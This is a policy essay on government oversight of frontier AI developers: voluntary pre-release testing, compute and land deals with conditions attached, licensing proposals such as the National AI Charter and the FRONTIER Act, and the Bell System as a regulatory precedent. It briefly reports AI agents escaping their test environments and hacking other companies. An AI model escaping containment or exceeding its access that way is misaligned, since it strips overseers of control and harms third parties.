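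*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field, based on the opinions of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI first in importance and public–private partnerships on AI security sixth. The partnerships would fund protection that no single company could justify paying for alone. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with developers and help them vet staff who handle sensitive systems.

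Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the paper's recommendations, including the one on partnerships. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both this paper and RAND's 2024 report, so the paper is not independent confirmation of the report. The basic claim is still plausible, since defence contractors with far longer experience of foreign spies have lost secrets to them.

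The state also gains influence by helping developers with security. An agency that vets a developer's staff has a say in who can work there, and one that helps guard the model weights will know a good deal about what the developer is building.

### Supervisor, supplier or partner

Unlike bank supervisors, CAISI and the British institute cannot demand access to an unreleased model, choose what to examine or order the developer to fix what they find. The developer decides which version to share and when. It gets free testing from specialists, some with access to classified information, and can mention the testing when it launches the model. The government learns of dangerous abilities before they spread. Because both sides benefit, the institutes are probably more fairly described as partners than as suppliers, though the developer can leave the arrangement.

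In July 2026 CAISI's role came close to supervision, because the White House was holding back GPT-5.6 while CAISI tested it. The power to delay the release came from the president's office and had little to do with CAISI's agreement with OpenAI. An institute's role can therefore change suddenly even if its agreements stay the same, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they share.

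The strongest argument for voluntary access is that it might give testers more access than a legal duty would. Developers have handed over models without safeguards and had their engineers answer questions. A company compelled to cooperate might provide only the minimum its lawyers thought the law required. Voluntary testing can also begin without waiting for Congress, and testers can change their methods as fast as the models change. OpenAI's fixes in 2025 show the arrangement working well, though they probably cost little compared with postponing a launch. There is much less evidence about what a developer would do if a test gave it reason to shelve a profitable model.

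A developer could in effect withdraw from government testing without announcing it, by sharing a model only a few days before launch, when it is too late to change much. Companies that allowed more time for testing would then be at a competitive disadvantage.

Governments can withdraw too. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in the Straits Times article *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access depended on the US government, which had signed none of Britain's agreements. CAISI's position is no more secure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days, reportedly because officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department also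 took down a web page about the May agreements shortly after posting it, as The Cairo Review notes.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the American institute "a bit player" and the British one far larger and more powerful. This imbalance is odd, since most leading developers are American and the British institute can do little if the US government tells those companies not to cooperate.

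Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. Sanger describes a summer in which AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into other companies. The September White House accord, under which outside experts are to work inside the AI companies, is partly a response to that problem.

Congress could make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to dismantle by giving it a permanent legal basis. Lawmakers had drafted bills to do so by May 2026 but had passed none. Developers could still decline to take part unless the law also required them to.

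## State-provided computing power with conditions attached

Government testers have little to offer developers in return for access, so they depend on developers' goodwill. A government can ask for firmer promises if it supplies something that developers need, such as chips, supercomputer time, land, electricity or quick permits. The developer stays private and accepts certain duties in exchange.

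The conditions may cover security (guarding model weights, vetting staff and investors), safety testing, openness (publishing results or sharing models), building in the country or buying its chips, and public benefit, such as offering spare capacity to small firms.

### Federal land for data centres

In his last week in office, President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directing the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that companies could lease for data centres capable of training frontier models. The government offered land and faster permits but no money. Tenants would pay market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, power lines and decommissioning.

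The order also listed terms for the departments to write into the leases. Companies would have to:

- follow government standards for protecting model weights and other property at the site;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help it evaluate models developed or run there;
- report their investors, and limit the role of any whom the departments considered a security risk;
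- give the government access to the models for national security work at market rates or better;
- buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour;
- buy some American-made chips, or plan how to start using them;
- draw up plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups on equal terms.

These terms were less strict than they appear. The departments had to include them only where they judged that doing so served national security or the public interest, and the last one exempted all capacity dedicated to frontier training. The institute could not veto releases. Still, the lease would have required a developer on federal land to cooperate with the government on testing, an obligation no American developer has today.

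President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), provides more support with fewer conditions. The support includes loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments, and a project can qualify by spending $500 million or by needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order contains no terms on model testing or weight security. It also presumes that the government has no substantial control over a project when federal aid covers less than half its cost, which exempts such aid from the usual environmental review.

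The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said that Biden's order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". This objection explains the removal of the clean-power term, but not of the terms on testing and weights.

The next day the Department of Energy chose four sites (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the leases are "as is, where is", so a company takes the land in its current state and builds, runs and eventually dismantles everything on it. For the Idaho site, the department expects projects to be viable without direct government funding but lets applicants offer the department computing power (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*,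 2025).

In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced a deal for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, four months after a similar deal for a plant in Ohio. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion. The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build gas plants and batteries with more capacity than the campus needs, so that surplus electricity can go to the regional grid. The announcement covers power in detail but mentions no duties concerning AI models. Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants at the time, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). Terms in the department's lease would not bind those tenants unless Brookfield passed them on in its own contracts.

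### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. Trump launched it in November 2025 through the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The department is to build a platform that combines supercomputers at its national laboratories, cloud computing and federal scientific data, and companies can join through partnership agreements. The order requires the department to set strict cybersecurity rules, vet everyone who uses the platform, and settle who owns the resulting inventions. It does not require partners to submit their models for safety testing.

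| Condition | Biden's data centre order (revoked) | Trump's data centre order | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards for weights and hardware; checks on investors | Security considerations at military sites | Vetting of users; cybersecurity standards |
| Safety testing | Agreement to help with evaluations | None | None |
| Openness | No duty to publish | None | Left to later ownership and licensing policies |
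| Domestic location | Federal sites; American-made chips | Federal sites available, not compulsory | Compliance with export controls |
| Public benefit | New clean power; spare computing power for start-ups | None in the order; surplus power at Paducah | A general aim to "maximize public benefit" |

So far, the companies have been the ones giving computing power away. In October 2026, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The total is about eight times the $293 million that the department offered research teams in one Genesis funding round. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the companies presumably count credits at the price customers pay, which is more than they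 cost to provide.

Companies contributing to the Genesis Mission expect something in return. An industry executive quoted in Host's *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (2026) said that "the revenue will flow" after the initial investment. Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories. By October, the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

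A government that accepts donated computing power can hardly attach conditions to it, so its better asset is data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the national laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data through simulations on a scale nobody else can match, while developers are running short of good training data. Congress has provided $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models with industry.

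According to the same article, security conditions matter because several of these laboratories work on nuclear weapons. A hacker trying to steal a company's model might come across weapons information, and the government might mistake a commercial theft for spying on its nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone who wants laboratory data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

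### Public research machines

Other programmes provide access to publicly funded machines, mostly for users much smaller than a frontier developer. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers and teachers free time on supercomputers and donated cloud services. Its main track is for open research. Britain's AI Research Resource offers time on university-run machines, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol. The British government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support the country's AI companies.

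The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that also offer technical help. Start-ups and small firms can use them free of charge for research and innovation, and the conditions mainly concern who may apply and for what purpose. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects private investors to provide most of the money. These would be large enough to interest a serious developer, so the EU could reasonably attach more conditions to their use.

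### What a developer will accept

A developer will accept a deal only if the computing power is worth more to it than the conditions cost. The computing power is worth what the developer would have paid for it elsewhere, plus the value of any time saved. Meeting the conditions uses staff and equipment, loses sales through delay, and reveals secrets that competitors can use. Duties the developer would carry out anyway add no cost.

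Suppose a government offers computing time worth $50 million to two developers, one small and one large, and attaches three conditions. The figures are invented.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from the new model | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Value of the computing time | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of extra weight security | $15 million | $5 million |
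| Cost of a one-month delay for testing | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of publishing its methods | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Total cost of the conditions | $45 million | $3.005 billion |

The small developer accepts and gains $5 million. The large one refuses, although it would accept the security condition if that were the only one, because it already has most of the protections in place. Delay and disclosure cost a developer more as its sales grow, but the computing time is worth the same $50 million to both. Free computing time therefore secures the most safety measures from the companies least likely to build the most dangerous models.

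The testing condition may cost less than the table suggests, because some customers will wait a month for a better model and testers can often work while the developer prepares the launch. A government that wants a large developer to agree should therefore make its testing quick and predictable, which costs far less than a bigger subsidy.

### Where the state has something to offer

Public machines are small by the standards of frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating AI data centre, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946. Epoch estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear weapons research and one of the most powerful in the world,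 draws about 30 megawatts, roughly a thirty-fifth as much as New Carlisle. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, while the first Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 in September 2024.

Governments will struggle to match the largest AI data centres. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold in three years, so a public machine that matched it when the government placed the order would be far behind by the time it opened. A public machine can be very useful to a university or a start-up, but OpenAI or Anthropic could easily do without it.

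Land and power for a large site can be worth much more to a developer than free computing time. If a $100 billion campus earned 10% a year, opening it a year earlier would be worth about $10 billion to the landlord and tenant together. That would more than cover even the large developer's $3 billion of costs in the example above.

But this applies only if building on federal sites is faster. The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, while Epoch projects that Microsoft will complete a larger data centre in Wisconsin in 2028. Companies built the biggest data centres operating today without federal land. The government would have more to offer if permits or grid connections became much harder to get elsewhere.

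### Enforcing the conditions

A government can release computing time in instalments and cut off a developer that breaks the terms. It can also reserve a right of clawback, which lets it take back support after a breach.

Metering works best while the developer is still training. Suppose the small developer gets its $50 million of computing time in five instalments of $10 million, and would save $20 million by breaking its promise to publish. After four instalments it has only $10 million left to lose, so the threat of a cut-off no longer outweighs the gain. Once training ends, the developer has the weights and can run them on anyone's machines. Governments can reduce this problem by asking for as much as possible before the last instalment, such as tests of the partly trained model.

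Duties that apply after training need a clawback. If the government could recover the full $50 million and had an even chance of detecting a breach, the developer would expect to lose $25 million by breaching, slightly more than it would save. This assumes the developer still has the money, which a start-up that has spent everything on salaries would not.

In *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation advises the Energy Department to have a partner's rights revert automatically if the partner breaks security rules. It also recommends scaling the government's share of intellectual property to its share of the investment, and tying funding to milestones. The proposed milestones are American jobs, patents and manufacturing, so safety would need separate ones. Automatic reversion would deter carelessness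 but couldn't retrieve model weights that someone had already copied.

Conditions attached to one model also do not cover the developer's next one. The French developer Mistral used Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, while preparing its first model in 2023, and released that model's weights for anyone to use. Five months later it kept the weights of its new flagship model private and sold access through Microsoft. Nothing suggests that Mistral broke any promise, but public support for its early work gave the public no claim on its later models.

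Land gives the government leverage for longer, since a developer needs somewhere to run its models after training them. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that about 30% of the spending at Paducah would go on construction and power, and the rest on servers, chips and other equipment. On a $100 billion project, the companies could in principle move about $70 billion worth of equipment to another site but would have to leave about $30 billion behind. However, the government can use this leverage only through terms already in the lease. Ending the lease would eliminate local jobs and leave the department with an enormous empty data centre, so smaller penalties written into the lease would be more credible.

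### Subsidies for the biggest companies

Critics object that public support goes to companies that need it least. The Idaho offer of up to 100,000 acres, for example, is aimed at well-capitalized developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Favoring such companies is hard to avoid when one site can cost tens of billions of dollars. The government can still ask large tenants to make room for smaller ones, as Biden's order did. The order also told the departments to choose at least one qualified bid from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, and to consult the attorney general about the effects on competition.

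Another objection is that governments weaken their conditions to attract developers. A company that dislikes the terms can build on private land or in another country, and the American terms on testing and weight security lasted only six months. But a new president dropped those terms well before the target date for starting construction, so nobody learned whether developers would have accepted them. Governments can probably keep the conditions that burden developers least. A large developer already has good reasons to guard its weights, for example, and would lose little by promising the government to do so.

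The government can most easily add conditions before it signs an agreement. When the National Nuclear Security Administration picked the contractor Amentum in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the agency emphasized that they still had to negotiate a lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

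## Licensed operators

A licensing requirement would bind all developers, because it makes an activity unlawful without prior permission, whereas a lease on federal land binds only the developers that want the land. The licensing authority can attach conditions to the permission, suspend it or withdraw it.

Licensing is stricter than registration, reporting duties and voluntary testing, all of which let a firm operate until someone stops it. Registration only requires a firm to tell the government that it exists. A reporting duty requires it to disclose certain things, such as accidents. Voluntary testing, such as CAISI's, leaves the release decision with the developer. A utility franchise is more demanding than a licence, since the firm also accepts price control and a duty to serve in return for a protected market.

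A licensing law requires the developer to produce evidence before releasing a model, so the model stays off the market if officials are slow or undecided. Without such a law, officials who are worried about a model have to find a legal ground to act and gather the evidence themselves.

### Reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors. An applicant submits the design, a study of earthquake and flood risks at the site, emergency plans, and proof that it can pay for the plant and run it. The NRC grants the licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public. This can take years. For example, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two more reactors in March 2008 and got their licence in February 2012.

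The NRC supervises a plant for as long as it runs. It stations resident inspectors at each plant, who can enter the control room at any hour and read the operating company's records of faults. It moves them on after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. In March 1987, after learning that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, although no accident had happened. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

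A bank charter licenses the firm and lets it design its own products. The founders of a national bank apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, which examines their business plan, their capital and the record of their managers. Examiners then inspect the bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanent teams. The government can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its managers or, in the worst cases, close it.

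Examiners do not always use these powers in time. By the Federal Reserve's count, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them.

A frontier developer resembles a reactor operator in that one of its products could do enormous harm, and a bank in that it changes its products constantly. If every model needed its own licence, the law would have to define how large an update must be to require fresh approval. The NRC has a rule of this sort, which lets reactor operators make some changes without prior approval so long as the changes don't undermine the safety analysis behind the licence.

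### The National AI Charter framework

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed licensing both AI companies and their riskier models. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the proposal takes continuous oversight and the separation of businesses from bank charters, and testing before release from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

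Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on smaller companies. The leading frontier developers are all worth far more than $1 billion, so each would need to win a vote in Congress. The framework is modeled on modern bank chartering, but this requirement is closer to the system of the early nineteenth century, when state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time and some applicants bribed legislators to get them. New York's Free Banking Act of 1838 replaced these votes with general conditions that any applicant could meet.

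Charters would need reapproval every ten years, which gives the public a fixed occasion to change the terms but also lets politicians use renewal to fight over other issues. In 1832, an election year, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States and made the veto part of his campaign. Ten years is also a long time in AI. In 2016, OpenAI was a new research non-profit with no products to sell. Keeping models safe would therefore depend mostly on the inspections between renewals.

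Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, much as the heads of listed companies have certified financial reports since 2002. Perjury covers only statements that the speaker does not believe, so an executive who thought a dangerous model was safe would not commit perjury by certifying it. The more likely benefit is that executives would demand written evidence from their staff before signing.

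A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, because Jayapal wants to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that she confirmed on 1 December that Amazon's cloud division would have to give up one or the other. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. Google, which has its own chips, data centres, search engine and models, would have to break up under several of these rules. Companies would probably fight this provision hardest, and it has the least to do with whether a particular model is safe.

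Under the testing provision, developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown. Jayapal wrote in an op-ed, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), that the system would ban models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Taken literally, the last phrase covers any chatbot that can write a convincing letter, since the letter could be used for fraud, so a bill would need a much narrower test.

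Other terms bar the use of copyrighted work without consent and payment, restrict the use of surveillance data, and forbid companies to make employees train the systems meant to replace them. A tax on certain uses of data would fund payments to Americans. Jayapal argues that these terms belong in one charter because the harms all stem from the companies' business models and because lobbyists have been able to stall narrower bills one at a time. But a single charter makes each term a possible ground for closing a company. An authority would hardly shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users over a copyright dispute, and the company would know it. The framework's civil penalties are a more believable threat for most breaches.

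The framework also does not define "AI company". A hospital that adapts a free model to sort its records could need a charter under some definitions but not others.

### Duties without a licence

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would not require developers to get permission. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size, measured over three years:

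- All of them would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization, which checks whether their precautions are adequate.

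The bill licenses only the verifiers. Applicants propose their own testing methods, and a new under secretary of commerce decides whether the methods are adequate and whether the applicant is independent of the industry. A verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had found the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict even though the developers hire them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

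"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reactor operators face a stricter rule, since the NRC may not use the value of their electricity to justify less than adequate protection.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could still suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would have made it harder for the White House to improvise limits on GPT-5.6, as it did in June.

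Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The thresholds are another weakness because the under secretary may raise them but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law.

In June, OpenAI proposed a still lighter system in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the requirement meaningless by underfunding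 CAISI, without repealing it.

| | National AI Charter framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission to operate | Every AI company | Verifiers only | No developer |
| Step before release | Federal approval of high-risk systems | Published report | CAISI evaluation of the most capable models |
| Power to stop a model | Refusal, shutdown order or loss of charter | Temporary emergency order | None for CAISI |
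| If officials are slow | The model waits | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead |
| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Barred on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits | Overridden on frontier safety |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal falls between these proposals. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing would work as a licence only if a bad result could keep a model off the market.

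### Should approval come first?

Jayapal argues that AI harms spread too fast for enforcement afterwards, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter the next offence. This argument is most convincing for published weights, which nobody can recall, and for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth. It is less convincing for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict them after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Delaying a release also does harm, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them. And a licence required only at release would not have covered the agents that escaped their test environments last summer. To prevent such escapes, the state would have to license training and internal use, which is a much larger intrusion.

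Approval also assumes that officials can tell in advance which models are dangerous. Engineers know what a meltdown is and can calculate its likelihood from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nothing comparable exists for AI. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities, and that CAISI would have to develop them with the companies whose models it was evaluating.

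Suppose, hypothetically, that a review costs $2 billion in delay, and that without it a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If the review catches half of the dangerous models, it prevents $5 billion of expected damage and is well worth the delay. If it catches only a tenth, it prevents $1 billion, which is less than it costs, and the public may trust the approved models more than it should.

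Licensing the operator partly avoids the problem of predicting what a model will do. Inspectors can already check whether a company guards its weights, can shut a model down and reports its accidents. Bank examiners similarly judge whether a bank controls its lending, though they can't foresee which loans will fail. A licence of this kind does not guarantee that any particular model is safe.

Finally, licensing works only if the state can stop those who operate without a licence. Nobody can hide a power reactor, and a bank needs access to the payment system. American officials could also find a frontier training run, because it needs a very large data centre. Foreign developers are harder to reach. The government could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed Chinese model, but it could not stop people who have downloaded the weights, or hackers abroad, from using it. Requiring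 chartered companies to be able to shut their systems down would in effect forbid them to publish the weights of high-risk models, so only foreign companies would publish them. How much foreign competition matters depends on the size of the American lead. If rivals are a year behind, a one-month review would reduce the lead only slightly, but if they are two months behind, a three-month review would put them ahead.

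Licensing also unintentionally keeps out small competitors. A $20 million review takes 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 40% from one that earns $50 million. In banking, though, regulation may have deterred fewer new firms than its critics often suggest. Americans founded about 100 banks a year before 2008 and only about three a year just afterwards, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any new rules, mainly because of low interest rates and a weak economy. Thresholds like the FRONTIER Act's avoid most of the problem by exempting small developers, while Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to get a charter.

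### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse.

The FRONTIER Act will probably be among them. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a stronger version, which would let states keep stricter laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These orders would address Fathom's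 complaint and make the bill more like bank supervision, though developers still would not need a licence. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Jayapal has not yet introduced her charter framework as a bill. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that is closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is. It would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, and impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

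President Trump has endorsed "self-policing" by the companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He could veto any of these proposals, and Democrats could not override him without Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act does have some Republican support, including that of its lead sponsor.

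## The regulated telephone monopoly and Bell Labs

A regulated utility gives up control of its prices, unlike a licensed operator. The largest American example was the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) that ran most of the country's telephones until 1984. It was also the leading technology company of its day, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than a water company.

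### The bargain

Thousands of independent telephone companies competed with AT&T, and in 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. It also took control of Western Union, the main telegraph company. In 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T. According to *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*, Congress was considering nationalizing the long-distance network at the time.

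AT&T settled with the attorney general through a letter dated 19 December 1913. In it, vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and connect independent ones to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), the president found it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered to adjust to competition.

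The Kingsbury Commitment produced little competition. AT&T's purchases fell from about 136,000 telephones in 1912 to 23,000 in 1914 but were back to 132,000 by 1917, according to the website History of Computer Communications. In 1921 Congress decided consolidation was the better policy and let telephone companies merge with regulators' approval. By 1934 the Interstate Commerce Commission had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes the commitment as setting the terms on which AT&T bought out its rivals for two decades.

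This suited AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, who thought telephones were most useful when everyone was on one system and accepted public regulation in return for running it. He called his aim "universal service", which at first meant that any telephone could reach any other, and later that every household could afford one.

The Communications Act of 1934 completed the arrangement by creating the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and requiring carriers to serve anyone who reasonably asked, at "just and reasonable" rates. Carriers also needed the FCC's permission to build new long-distance lines, which kept rivals out. State commissions controlled local rates, and regulators used long-distance revenue to hold down local bills. The share of households with a telephone rose from 37% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970, though rising incomes probably explain much of the increase. AT&T's managers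 decided what to build, and customers paid for it through rates the commissions controlled.

### How regulators set the price

Regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which allows a utility enough revenue to cover its costs and earn a set return on the capital it has invested:

Revenue allowed = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital)

Suppose a telephone company spends $400 million a year on operations and its equipment loses $100 million in value. It has $2 billion invested, and the regulator allows an 8% return. The company may collect $400 million + $100 million + $160 million = $660 million. With three million lines, that is $220 per line per year.

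If the company cuts its operating costs by $30 million, the regulator lowers its allowed revenue to $630 million at the next review, and its profit stays at $160 million. The company keeps the saving only until then, so it has little reason to look for more savings. If it spends an extra $20 million on research and the regulator accepts the expense, each customer pays about $7 more a year and the shareholders lose nothing.

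In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a company also buys too much capital. Let K be its capital, L its labour, w the wage, r what investors require for each dollar of capital, and s the return the regulator allows. R is revenue, which depends on K and L. Leaving depreciation aside:

Profit = R − wL − rK

The regulator requires R − wL to be no more than sK. When the limit binds, R − wL equals sK, so:

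Profit = (s − r)K

If s is greater than r, the company can raise its profit only by adding capital. To see how far it will go, economists attach a multiplier, λ, to the regulator's limit. It measures how much profit the company would gain if the limit rose by a dollar, and lies between 0 and 1. The company then maximizes:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

At the maximum, a little more labour or capital adds nothing to this expression. That gives two conditions:

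- Extra revenue from one more unit of labour = w
- Extra revenue from one more unit of capital = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

The company hires labour until the extra revenue just covers the extra wages. But it keeps adding capital after the extra revenue has fallen below r, as if capital were cheaper than it is. Producing the same service at the lowest cost would take less capital and more labour.

The table compares two ways of providing the same service. Investors require 7%, the regulator allows 9%, and the figures are invented.

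| | Less capital | More capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1,000 million | $1,500 million |
| Operating cost | $300 million | $280 million |
| True cost of capital (7%) | $70 million | $105 million |
| True total cost | $370 million | $385 million |
| What customers pay (9% return) | $390 million | $415 million |
| Profit above the cost of capital | $20 million | $30 million |

The company prefers the plan that wastes $15 million a year, because it earns $10 million more. Customers pay for both.

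The Averch-Johnson result doesn't hold if the allowed return is no higher than the cost of capital. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* notes that it also depends on assumptions about future returns, so a company that expects a harsher regulator will hesitate to buy equipment that lasts for decades. The evidence is mixed. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, cites four studies from the 1970s that found too much capital at electric utilities. But the economist Paul Joskow argued in 1974 that regulators mostly left companies alone unless they asked to raise prices, which would make the limit on profit much looser than the theory assumes.

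### Chips as the rate base

A frontier developer's main capital would be computing power. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If a regulator allowed a developer to earn two percentage points more than its cost of capital on $100 billion of chips, the developer would make an extra $2 billion a year. With twice the chips it would make an extra $4 billion, provided the regulator agreed that it needed them. A researcher who found a way to train the same model on half the chips would halve the company's extra profit.

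That is an awkward incentive for a government worried about the pace of AI, since more chips generally mean more capable models. Developers would also have a reason to buy chips they now rent, because they would recover rent paid to a cloud company as an operating cost but earn no return on it.

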